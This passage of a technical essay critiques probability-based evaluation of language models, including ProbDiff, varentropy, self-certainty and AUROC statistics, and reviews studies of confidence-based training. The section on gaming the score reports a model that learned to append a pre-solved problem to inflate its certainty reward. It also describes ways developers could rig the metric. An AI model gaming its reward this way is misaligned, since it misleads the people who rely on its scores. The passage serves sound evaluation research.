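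The low shares on AlpacaEval are another reason not to treat the score as an absolute measure of quality. Even Yi, which beat the benchmark's baseline in nearly 30% of comparisons, failed the ProbDiff test on about 94% of the prompts.

### When a model leaves its answer alone

If a model returns its answer unchanged, the revision gap is zero and the answer passes. Xia and colleagues intend this, since a model that finds nothing to improve may well have given a good answer. But the model may also be bad at finding mistakes.

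Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions*, studied how 29 open-weight models revise their answers without outside help. OLMo-3-7B correctly answered 533 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K. When prompted to keep or change each answer, it explicitly kept 869, and the software kept another 432 by default. After revision, 533 answers were still correct. If ProbDiff scored the 1,301 kept answers, all of them would pass, so the model would score about 99% despite being right 40% of the time. Zhang asked for a verdict instead of a rewrite, so ProbDiff's instruction might have led to more changes. But even the 869 answers the model explicitly kept far outnumber the 533 it got right.

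On AlpacaEval, unchanged answers can't have been common, because they would all have passed and no model had more than 6.33% of its answers pass. They could still make up most of the answers that passed. If Yi returned 14 more answers unchanged than WizardLM did, that alone would explain Yi's lead over WizardLM.

How often a model changes its answers also depends on the wording of the revision instruction. Zhang gave 11 models five revision instructions on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while keeping each model's first answers fixed. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch answers increased changes from right to wrong more than changes from wrong to right.

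Revision can also improve an answer a great deal, and ProbDiff may then penalize the model for it. Xia and colleagues illustrate their method with a puzzle in which A is the father of B and B is the father of C. One model correctly calls A the grandfather of C and then changes this to great-grandfather, which lowers the probability and counts against the model. If a model instead started with "great-grandfather" and corrected itself, the correction might also count against it. ProbDiff scores the revised answer after the original question alone, where the model had preferred the wrong answer, so the right one may get a lower probability.

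In Zhang's study, revision raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K from 17.4% to 43.0%. It corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 right answers wrong. The revision gap can't distinguish a correction from a new mistake if both make the text less probable.

Changes in length can also move the score, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, and dividing by the number of tokens removes only part of the effect. Suppose a 50-token answer has a mean log-probability of −0.5, and the revision adds 50 tokens of predictable elaboration with a mean of −0.3. The mean rises to −0.4, a gap of +0.1, although the original 50 tokens haven't changed. Cutting the elaboration would then produce a gap of −0.1 and a fail, even if the shorter answer is better.

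### Why revise instead of sampling again?

The main reason Xia and colleagues give for revising answers is that greedy decoding leaves nothing to resample. That makes sense if the goal is to assess a model exactly as the benchmark runs it, but it doesn't justify avoiding sampling altogether. A tester can sample mathematics answers at temperature 1 to measure the spread and use greedy decoding separately to measure accuracy.

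Revision takes less compute than measuring variance because it needs only two answers per prompt instead of many. But its result depends on the revision instruction, the model's skill and habits in editing, and the second temperature, none of which affects the spread across responses.

### Comparison with GPT-4 and human raters

Xia and colleagues also checked individual revisions, asking whether GPT-4 and three volunteers with expertise in language processing thought the answer had improved when the log-probability rose and worsened when it fell. The volunteers scored each revision as better (1), the same (0) or worse (−1). The table gives the percentage of cases in which ProbDiff conflicted with the raters.

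| Benchmark | Conflict with GPT-4 (%) | Conflict with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlignBench | 3.84 | 4.49 |
| MT-Bench | 6.45 | 4.84 |

These figures seem to show agreement of about 95%, but that depends on how the paper counted revisions that the raters considered equally good, which it doesn't explain. It also doesn't give the number of revisions. If the raters consider 90 of 100 revisions equally good, and only five of the other ten count as conflicts, the conflict rate is 5%. ProbDiff would then be no better than a coin toss on the revisions that made a difference.

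Something like this probably happened. More than 80% of the original Qwen's revisions on AlignBench lowered the log-probability. If the raters saw revisions like these, and equal ratings counted as conflicts, they would have had to rate nearly all of the less probable revisions as worse, which would be strange for rewrites meant as improvements. Xia and colleagues note that replacing a word with a synonym clearly lowers the log-probability without affecting quality, and that this weakens the correlation with both GPT-4 and people, but they don't report the correlation.

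Another problem is that the check tests whether a revision improved an answer, while ProbDiff is meant to show whether one model is better than another. A model could improve every one of its first answers and raise their probability each time. ProbDiff would then give it a share of 100%, and the raters would agree with every verdict, even if all the first answers were poor.

Xia and colleagues describe their results as on par with GPT-4's in the abstract, but they are more cautious in their statement of limitations. They write that ProbDiff can't measure the size of an improvement, and they recommend it as an auxiliary method for following trends. The results from the fine-tuned models support that use better than the comparison of four models does, because the fine-tuned versions of Qwen shared a tokenizer and most of their training.

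### The released code and the lack of replications

If the scripts scored a revision with the first answer still in the context, a lightly edited answer would look very probable because the model could mostly copy. The description of the *ProbDiff* code (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) repeats the formula with only the original question as context. It also lists vLLM, a program for running language models that can return log-probabilities as it generates text. Anyone who reruns the scripts should check that they don't score the revision with those values, since the model generates the revision with the first answer in the context.

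The published results are more consistent with the formula. On AlpacaEval, at least 93% of each model's revisions lost more than 0.05 per token, which would be surprising if they had been scored in the context where the model had just written them at a temperature of 0.1.

Temperature needs the same check. According to a thread on vLLM's forum, *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*, the newer V1 engine computes log-probabilities before it applies the temperature, but Xia and colleagues used the older version 0.3.0. If a program applied the temperature first, the tokens in revisions generated at 0.1 would nearly all have probabilities close to 1, and nearly all the revisions would pass.

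No independent replication of ProbDiff appears to have been published. A useful replication would include many more than four models, sample answers and revisions at the same temperature, and repeat each run to measure how much the shares vary by chance. It would also report unchanged answers separately and compute the spread across responses to the same prompts, to show whether revision adds anything to plain resampling.

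## What besides ability changes a model's spread

Suppose two models answer the same prompts at the same temperature and at similar length, and one has half the spread of the other. Under the hypothesis of Xia and colleagues, the model with the smaller spread is better. But how a developer builds and trains a model also affects how sharply it concentrates probability, sometimes with little change in accuracy. A tester has to check for these other causes before attributing the difference to ability.

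### Model family

Some models have sharp distributions even when the task calls for flat ones. In *D-Models and E-Models* (2026), Gu, Shen and colleagues gave eight chat models a probability distribution and asked for hundreds of numbers drawn from it. In a skewed task, 2 should come up 70% of the time, and 1, 3 and 4 should come up 10% each. In a flat task, 4 should come up 20% of the time, and the other numbers from 1 to 9 should come up 10% each. Each model did each task ten times at temperature 1. The e-score is the probability of the most likely token, averaged over all steps.

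Four models generally had e-scores above 0.9, even in the flat task, where no number should get more than 0.2. Gu and colleagues call these models D-models, for deterministic. They are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and DeepSeek-V3. Gu and colleagues call Mistral-Small, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o E-models, for exploratory. The E-models' probabilities followed the target more closely but were still sharper than the task required.

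Both classes produced lists with roughly similar frequencies. A D-model put nearly all its probability on one number at each step, but that number changed from step to step. If a model put all its probability on one number at every step of the flat task and still got the overall frequencies right, its probabilities would differ from the target by an average of 0.196 per number. Llama-3.1-8B's differed by 0.193 and Mistral-Small's by 0.048. Gu and colleagues checked whether the D-models were compensating for numbers that had appeared too rarely, but the correlations were very low, so it remains unclear how these models get the overall frequencies right.

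The classes don't follow ability. Llama-3.1-8B is in the same class as the far larger DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is in the same class as its much stronger successor, GPT-4o. Gu and colleagues report that E-models are better at recommending films from a list of candidates, but DeepSeek-V3, a D-model, had the highest precision of all eight models. The difference in sharpness also appears in tasks other than drawing numbers. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen-2.5's top probability for the first token was usually close to 1, while Mistral-Small's was often lower.

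A sharper model doesn't always have the smaller spread. The table compares the varentropy per token of two imaginary models on the number tasks.

| Model | Skewed task | Flat task |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the target at every step | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Gives one number 0.97 and shares the rest equally | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The sharper model has the lower variance on the skewed task. On the flat task, its variance is more than ten times the other model's, because it occasionally picks a number to which it gave a very low probability. Which family looks steadier can therefore depend on the choice of prompts.

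Eight models are too few to show how common each class is, and the boundary between the classes isn't sharp, since GPT-3.5-Turbo had an e-score of 0.897 on the skewed task. But the number tasks are a simple check because they require almost no knowledge. If two models differ as much on them as on the real prompts, model family is a likely explanation. Including two or more models of known rank from each family also helps. If the families differ by more than their own strong and weak members do, the spread can't rank models across families.

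### Consistent answers and correct answers

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option will give the same answer almost every time, whether or not the answer is right. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat their answers. They asked 23 small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) and three medium ones (50 to 80 billion) each multiple-choice question ten times. They called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. The table shows some results for MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, at a temperature of 0.7.

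| Model | Accuracy (%) | Questions answered consistently (%) | Consistent answers that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 47.8 | 49 | 65 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.0 | 25 | 93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63.4 | 62 | 80 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 68.7 | 98 | 71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5 | 96 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 82.5 | 91 | 87 |

The medium models are more accurate and more consistent than the small ones, so consistency does reflect large differences in ability. It is a poor guide to differences within each size group. DeepSeek LLM 7B is less accurate than Llama-3-8B but consistent on twice as many questions. The three medium models rank in exactly the reverse order on consistency as on accuracy, though this would happen by chance one time in six. Mixtral gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on 29% of all questions.

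In the published table, the rows for two Granite models, one with 2 billion parameters and the other with 8 billion, are identical at all three temperatures, which suggests a copying error. The experiment also counted chosen options and didn't measure log-probabilities. A tester can still apply the same check to spread, using questions with known answers to see whether the steadier model is steady mainly on questions it gets right, or also on those it gets wrong.

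Instruction tuning raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 11 points but its consistency by 37. The share of questions that the model got consistently wrong rose from 2% to 12%.

### Post-training

Yang and colleagues compared pretrained models with their chat versions by branching factor, the effective number of possible next tokens. Post-training typically cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its original value. At the start of the answer, it fell by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2, equivalent to a drop in next-token entropy from 2.48 to 0.18 nats.

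Part of this drop has little to do with knowledge. When Yang and colleagues started a pretrained model's answer with a few words typical of a chat model, such as "Sure", its branching factor also fell rapidly. They conclude that post-training mostly steers a model towards predictable kinds of text it could already produce. A model that begins every answer with the same phrase will look steadier than one that varies its openings.

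Long reasoning has a similar effect. The branching factor usually falls as a text grows, so a model that reasons at length has few alternatives left when it reaches its final answer. But length explains only part of the effect. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by the lead researcher of the same study, compared models on MMLU after cutting their outputs to equal lengths. The Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had lower branching factors than ordinary chat models at every length.

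Post-trained models also make sharper predictions on their own text than on text from other sources. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of five large chat models' next-token predictions on their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. To check whether Llama's answers were simply easier to predict, they ran the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-70B on the same texts. It did not have lower entropy on Llama's answers than on the other models' answers.

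The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at around 70 billion. Larger models tend to be more capable, so a tester comparing models of different sizes could mistake the extra sharpness for a direct sign of ability.

The effect also depends on the training stage. In OLMo-3 32B, it was missing from the pretrained model. Supervised fine-tuning produced it, but only for text in the assistant's turn of a conversation. Preference training extended it to the user's turn and to plain text, and reinforcement learning widened the gap further. The system message also affected entropy, which was lowest when a model read its own text in its default role as an assistant and higher when the message gave it another role, such as a pirate.

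One proposed mechanism is that a model's next-token distribution becomes sharper when the text so far matches what the model would have predicted, and flatter after an unexpected word. An unlikely token early in an answer could therefore affect the log-probabilities of many later tokens as well as its own.

A tester with open weights can check for post-training effects by computing the spread for the pretrained and chat versions of each model. The two versions usually share a tokenizer, so the ratio of their spreads is safer to interpret than a comparison between model families. If two chat models rank in the opposite order to their pretrained versions, post-training probably produced the chat ranking. The tester can also run both chat models over the same answers from a third model and compare their average entropies. If the entropies differ only on the models' own answers, the difference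 may come from how each model's own text affects its predictions. Neither test is possible with a closed model, so the best option in that case is to compare models from the same stage of training.

### Reward and probability under the earlier model

A theorem about post-training seems at first to contradict Xia and colleagues, because it says that better answers are less probable. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from a standard description of training on human preferences. Let p(y) be the probability of an answer y under the model before this training, and let r(y) be the reward, a score that predicts how much people will like the answer. The ideal result of the training is a new model q with

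q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where β controls how far the new model may move from the old one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

If we sample many answers from q, their average log q is close to the negative of q's entropy, which is fixed. The average log p plus the average r/β must then also be nearly constant. If one large sample has an average r/β that is 10 higher than another's, its average log p must be about 10 lower.

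The probability p, which comes from the model before preference training, falls, but the chat model's own log-probability, log q, stays about the same in both samples. So the theorem doesn't imply that a chat model gives its better answers a lower probability, and it doesn't conflict with the hypothesis about spread.

Varentropy determines how many samples the result needs. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the average of N answers misses the constant by more than ε is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the varentropy of whole answers under q. For answers of 100 independent tokens with a varentropy of 1 each, V is 100. With 1,000 such answers, the chance of missing by more than 1 nat is at most 10%. With a single answer, the bound for the same margin is above 100%, so it is uninformative.

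The equation for log q also shows how preference training can change the spread. For whole answers, the variance under the chat model is

Var(log q) = Var(log p) + Var(r)/β² + 2 Cov(log p, r)/β

with all three terms calculated over answers from q. Two developers could start from the same pretrained model, use the same reward and choose different values of β, and their chat models would have different spreads. A curve is perfectly flat when every gain in reward exactly offsets a loss in log p. This depends on the reward and on β as much as on what the model knows.

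### Training a model on its own confidence

Some developers have made confidence the goal of training. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model samples several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more probable. Several research teams replaced the check with a measure of the model's own certainty, so they needed no answer key.

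Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained model, on 7,500 mathematics problems using self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token distributions are from uniform, averaged over the solution. They compared this model with a version trained on correct answers.

| Test | Before training (%) | Trained on correct answers (%) | Trained on self-certainty (%) |
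|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting program output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |

These gains support the idea behind the hypothesis, because greater certainty and better answers went together in this model. Self-certainty also separated right from wrong answers on MATH500 better after this training than after training on correct answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar improvement from rewarding low entropy.

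Longer runs and other models gave worse results. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three rewards on pretrained Qwen models: self-certainty, low token entropy and the mean log-probability of the solution. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps, then declined and eventually fell below its starting level. The early gains came mostly from better instruction-following, and reasoning improved only a little. As entropy fell, words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders a step, became less frequent. A Qwen model specialized in mathematics kept improving, while instruction-tuned models gained little or got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the instruction-tuned models' lower initial entropy.

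He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the rise and the fall. They analyse a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own sampled answers. If p is the probability of the majority answer, fully optimizing this reward once changes it to

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93, though real training moves only part of the way in each step. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a wrong majority grows just as fast as a right one. He et al. extend the argument to rewards based on confidence. All of these rewards amplify what the model already prefers, which helps only while its preferences are mostly right.

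In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained separately on each of 25 problems, with mean log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more certain of its greedy answer without changing whether that answer was right. On a large dataset, tuning the settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable run failed after about 1,000 steps. Training on small datasets was safer because it changed the model less.

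The type of failure depended on the reward. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities produced very short answers. Rewarding average entropy or mean log-probability led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded more slowly. Any of these changes would also affect a tester's measurements, because short answers and repetitive text can both make a model look certain.

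*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. Prolonged training on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting worked only for a Qwen model specialized in mathematics. On science questions, it improved Qwen2.5-3B temporarily, but the model collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output, which would have made it look extremely consistent. A Llama model could also learn from majority voting, but only after supervised training on written-out reasoning.

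Training a model on its own text can make it overconfident, even without an explicit reward for confidence. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) followed a model over six rounds on the same 600 multiple-choice questions. It found that such training changed the model's probabilities much as a lower sampling temperature would, and changed its knowledge far less.

This sharpening isn't inevitable. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the average update is zero, because its probabilities already match the data. Selecting among the samples breaks this balance. In an experiment with only one random seed, keeping the samples in which the model was most confident made its overconfidence worse.

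### How a developer could game the score

Xia and colleagues object to trained judges partly because a model in training can learn to exploit their weaknesses, but the same objection applies to their own score. If buyers or leaderboards ranked models by spread, developers would have a reason to train models to score well on it, and methods for doing so already exist.

A developer may be able to change the variance without training. In a typical model, multiplying the scores by five before the softmax leaves every greedy answer unchanged but makes the probabilities at temperature 1 equal to the old ones at temperature 0.2. In the customer-service example, this cuts the variance from 0.56 to 0.14. Multiplying by two would instead raise it to 0.78, so the developer has to choose the factor carefully.

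ProbDiff is just as easy to manipulate. A developer could train the model to repeat its previous answer whenever someone asks for an improvement, and the model would then pass the test on every prompt. The fine-tuned Qwen models may score high partly because their training accidentally taught them to do something similar.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that updating the scoring model during training may prevent one form of cheating. When a fixed copy of the original model calculated the self-certainty reward, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. This raised the average certainty and ruined the accuracy. It didn't happen when the scoring model was updated along with the model in training. ProbDiff resembles the updated version, since every model scores its own answers. But He and colleagues found collapse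 even with rewards from the model's current probabilities, so self-scoring is at best partial protection.

Better checks use information that the model's confidence can't supply:

- Measure accuracy on questions with known answers that the developer hasn't seen.
- Compute the log loss on recent human text. Artificially sharp probabilities are heavily penalized there whenever the next word is one the model had nearly ruled out.
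- For each model, find the temperature at which its probabilities best fit a set of correct answers, and recompute the spread with the adjusted probabilities. If the difference between the models disappears, it was probably a difference in temperature.
- Look for unusually short answers, repetition, appended material and unchanged revisions.

The log-loss test and the temperature adjustment need the model's weights, or at least its full next-token distributions. The accuracy test is the most useful for a closed model whose provider reports only the log-probability of each chosen token.

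### Checkpoints of one model

Xia and colleagues recommend their method for following trends, where many of these problems are smaller. Two checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from the same run have the same architecture, size and tokenizer, and the developer can use the same prompts, chat template and hardware for both. Model family therefore can't explain a difference in their spread. If both checkpoints come from the same stage of post-training, neither can the large drop in entropy between a pretrained model and its chat version.

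There is also evidence that sharpness follows ability in some training runs. Zhang and colleagues cite an empirical formula for reinforcement learning with verified answers:

R = −a eᴴ + b

R is performance, H is the average token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. Since eᴴ is the branching factor, performance in such a run rises linearly as the branching factor falls. A developer who fits the line to early checkpoints could estimate performance from entropy alone for a while.

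But this works only while the reward remains tied to correct answers. He et al. trained the same model once with rewards based on correct answers and once with rewards based on majority votes. Early in training, accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose about equally in both runs. Entropy fell faster with majority voting, so that run would have looked more successful by entropy alone. But continued training with majority voting made the model worse, even as its answers kept becoming more consistent.

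Factors other than ability that affect the spread can also change between checkpoints. A new training stage may begin, answers may become longer or more uniform in style, and a batch of training data may contain the model's own text. The developer may also keep whichever checkpoint has the smallest spread, which is a mild form of optimizing for small spread. Recording the training stage, the data and the average answer length with each checkpoint makes such changes easier to spot.

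The most direct safeguard is to grade a fixed set of labelled questions at regular intervals. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a developer could detect a large drop but not a slow decline of a point or two. If accuracy stalls or falls while the spread keeps shrinking, the spread is no longer a reliable sign of progress.

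## Scoring single answers and batches from one model

When all the answers come from one model, differences in their scores can't be due to the tokenizer or the model family. This makes it easier to test the claim that a model's answer is more likely to be good when its token probabilities are high or vary little. Researchers have tested this claim far more often than the claim about ranking models. Most score one answer at a time, so they use measures computed within a response, such as the mean or variance of its token log-probabilities.

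### How AUROC works

Suppose a model answers five questions and gets three right.

| Answer | Mean log-probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 | Yes |
| B | −0.35 | Yes |
| C | −0.40 | No |
| D | −0.60 | Yes |
| E | −0.90 | No |

Three correct answers and two wrong ones make six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher log-probability in five of them, all except D against C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every log-probability would not change it. A value well below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones, and reversing a score with an AUROC of 0.2 gives one with 0.8.

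If a model is right 70% of the time and the scores of its right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, keeping only the better-scoring half of its answers raises accuracy to about 76% at an AUROC of 0.6 and to about 88% at 0.8.

Most studies pool answers to different questions. A score can then perform well just because it correlates with question difficulty, even if it doesn't separate good answers from bad ones to the same question. Someone who wants to pick the best of ten answers to one question needs evidence from comparisons between answers to the same question.

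### Softmax-Var on chat answers

In the most direct test of within-response variance on chat answers, Huang and colleagues (2024) had two chat models with 7 billion parameters answer the questions in MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, 80 in each, and measured quality by GPT-4's scores. They report correlations because GPT-4 graded the answers instead of marking them right or wrong. Good answers should have low entropy, so the positive correlations for entropy and variance presumably have their signs reversed.

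| Measure | Llama 2, MT-Bench | Llama 2, Vicuna-Bench | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, Vicuna-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-Var | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Average token entropy | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Probability of the response | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Variance over ten sampled answers | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| The model's grade for its own answer | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
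| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Softmax-Var scored answers about as well as GPT-3.5, with almost no extra computation. Showing the models a reference answer, or correcting for the probability they assigned to that answer, raised the correlation by less than 0.04 on Vicuna-Bench. The models' own grades were poor mainly because such small models often failed to return a number from 1 to 10.

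With 80 questions, a correlation of 0.56 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.39 to 0.69, so the ranking of the better measures is uncertain. Answer length could also explain the result, because GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers and Huang and colleagues don't separate the effect of length from that of variance.

### Self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, introduced the measure that Zhao and colleagues later used as a training reward. For an answer of n tokens and a vocabulary of V entries, it is

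−(1/(nV)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V pᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary entry j at position i. The value is zero if every entry is equally likely and grows as the distribution becomes more uneven. Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, has a self-certainty of 0.20.

Every vocabulary entry has the same weight in the sum, so self-certainty depends mostly on how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. In a vocabulary of four words with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, self-certainty is 2.08. Lowering the last probability to 0.001 and adding the difference to the first raises self-certainty to 2.65, although the top probability rises only to 0.979. The measure also doesn't depend on which token the model chose. It requires the full distribution at every position, so a tester can't compute it from the 20 alternatives that commercial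 services return.

Kang and colleagues used self-certainty to choose among sampled answers to the same question. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 64 samples per question.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | CRUXEval-O (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 82.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Answer with the highest self-certainty | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Majority vote | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 |
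| Weighted vote | 91.0 | 64.1 | 50.9 |

Self-certainty clearly helped, but taking the most common final answer helped more. The weighted vote combines the two. It ranks the N samples by self-certainty, and the sample with rank r casts

(N − r + 1)ᵖ

votes for its answer. With p = 0 this is an ordinary majority vote, and a very large p leaves the decision to the top sample. Suppose the top-ranked of four samples gives one answer and the other three agree on another. With p = 1 the majority wins by 6 votes to 4, and with p = 2 the top sample wins by 16 to 14. The table uses p = 1.2, which gains at most 0.7 points over an ordinary vote.

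Kang and colleagues got poor results when they averaged self-certainty over the samples that shared an answer and chose the answer with the highest average. Accuracy on MATH fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64. An answer that appears only once can have an extreme average, and more samples produce more such answers.

Voting doesn't work for tasks such as writing programs, where almost every sample is different. On these tasks, self-certainty did better than greedy decoding with both models tested. It also didn't favour long responses or give high scores to responses that never reached an answer, as mean log-probability did.

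Self-certainty, average entropy and perplexity were all close to chance in a later test by Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), reported in *LPDS*. For each of three datasets, covering school mathematics, finance and engineering, they generated 1,000 variations of each of 100 problem templates by changing names and numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model as in the table, self-certainty had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56, average entropy 0.51 to 0.53, and perplexity 0.44 to 0.48. The measures ranked in the same order as in the earlier result.

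Mondorf and colleagues got 0.70 to 0.78 by counting how many tokens separated a response from the nearest correct response to another variation of the same problem. That shows there was something to detect, but the method isn't reference-free, because it needs correct responses for comparison.

### No single statistic works best

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) ran the most extensive test so far in *Entropy Sentinel*. They tested nine open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten science and mathematics benchmarks at a temperature of 0.5. They estimated the entropy at each position from the 20 most probable tokens, then summarized each answer's sequence of entropies with statistics such as the mean, standard deviation and maximum. They also computed the negative log-likelihood (NLL), or surprise, of the chosen tokens, as both an average and a sum over each answer.

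The table gives the AUROC of six statistics on MATH. A high value of each statistic counts as a prediction that the answer is wrong.

| Model | Mean entropy | Standard deviation of entropy | Highest entropy | Summed entropy | Average NLL | Summed NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
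| Qwen3 4B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

The sums usually do well, but they aren't always best. For Gemma 3 12B, the 25th percentile of entropy did better than any other statistic on both GSM8K and OlympiadBench. Every statistic in the table works well for the smaller Qwen model and poorly for the larger, so results for one model can be a poor guide to results for a closely related one.

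The standard deviation of entropy is the closest of these statistics to within-response variance. Its AUROC was above 0.5 in all 24 published combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.59 to 0.90, so answers with more uneven entropy were more often wrong. This supports the idea behind Softmax-Var, but it doesn't show that unevenness predicts errors any better than average entropy alone, because an answer with low entropy throughout has both a low average and a low standard deviation.

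For Phi-3.5-Mini, using the full vocabulary instead of the top 20 tokens typically changed the AUROC by only about 0.002. The sums remained among the strongest statistics when the temperature varied between 0.3 and 1.0, although the AUROC of average NLL improved from about 0.65 to 0.73.

### Why summing can reverse the result

For GPT-OSS 20B, average NLL is worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41 on MATH and 0.33 on GSM8K. Summed NLL scores 0.91 and 0.79 on the same answers. The sum is the average multiplied by the number of tokens, so answer length probably explains the difference. If wrong answers are usually much longer, their sums are higher even when their averages are lower.

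Wrong answers are likely to be longer because a model writes more on harder problems and may try several approaches before stopping. The experiment also cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, and a response cut off before its final result counts as wrong. Length can also lower the average. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, found that later tokens in a response tend to have higher probabilities because more context precedes them.

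But that can't be the whole explanation, because predictable later tokens would lower the mean entropy as well, and mean entropy scores 0.77 on MATH and 0.74 on GSM8K. Something must affect the chosen tokens without affecting the entropy. One very unlikely token in every answer, such as a formatting marker, would have this effect:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 200 | 1,000 |
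| Surprise from ordinary tokens | 20 | 150 |
| Surprise from one odd token | 20 | 20 |
| Summed NLL | 40 | 170 |
| Average NLL | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The ordinary tokens have a higher NLL in the wrong answer, at 0.15 each against 0.10, but its average NLL is lower because the odd token's NLL is averaged over more tokens. If this explanation is right, the highest NLL in an answer should be a poor predictor of correctness, and its AUROC is only 0.54 on MATH and 0.52 on GSM8K. The explanation and the role of length are both still guesses, because Memoli Buffa and Del Corro didn't test length alone on these benchmarks. A tester can settle both questions by computing the AUROC of the token count and looking at the least likely token in each answer.

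### Estimating the accuracy of a batch

Since the best statistic varies, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained a small classifier on graded answers to combine the statistics. It estimates the probability that each new answer is correct. The estimated accuracy of a batch is the average of these probabilities.

A batch estimate can be accurate even when the individual predictions don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If 700 of 1,000 answers are right and the classifier gives every answer a probability of 0.7, the batch estimate is perfect but the AUROC is 0.5. In the experiments, the error of the batch estimate had almost no relation to the AUROC for single answers, with an R² below 0.1.

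In the main test, the classifier was trained on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, and OlympiadBench, one of the hardest, and then used to estimate accuracy on the other eight. The average error ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-Mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. An error of 7 points, typical of the better models, is about what one would get by grading some 30 randomly chosen answers from each benchmark by hand. The correlation between estimated and true accuracy was at least 0.90 for eight of the nine models, but this is less informative than the average error because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that a rough estimate is enough to put them in order.

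The choice of training data affected the error most, and the type of classifier made much less difference. With a single training benchmark, the median error was between 20 and 27 points, depending on the model, and with four it was between 6 and 16. Training only on hard benchmarks gave the worst results, because the training data then included few correct answers.

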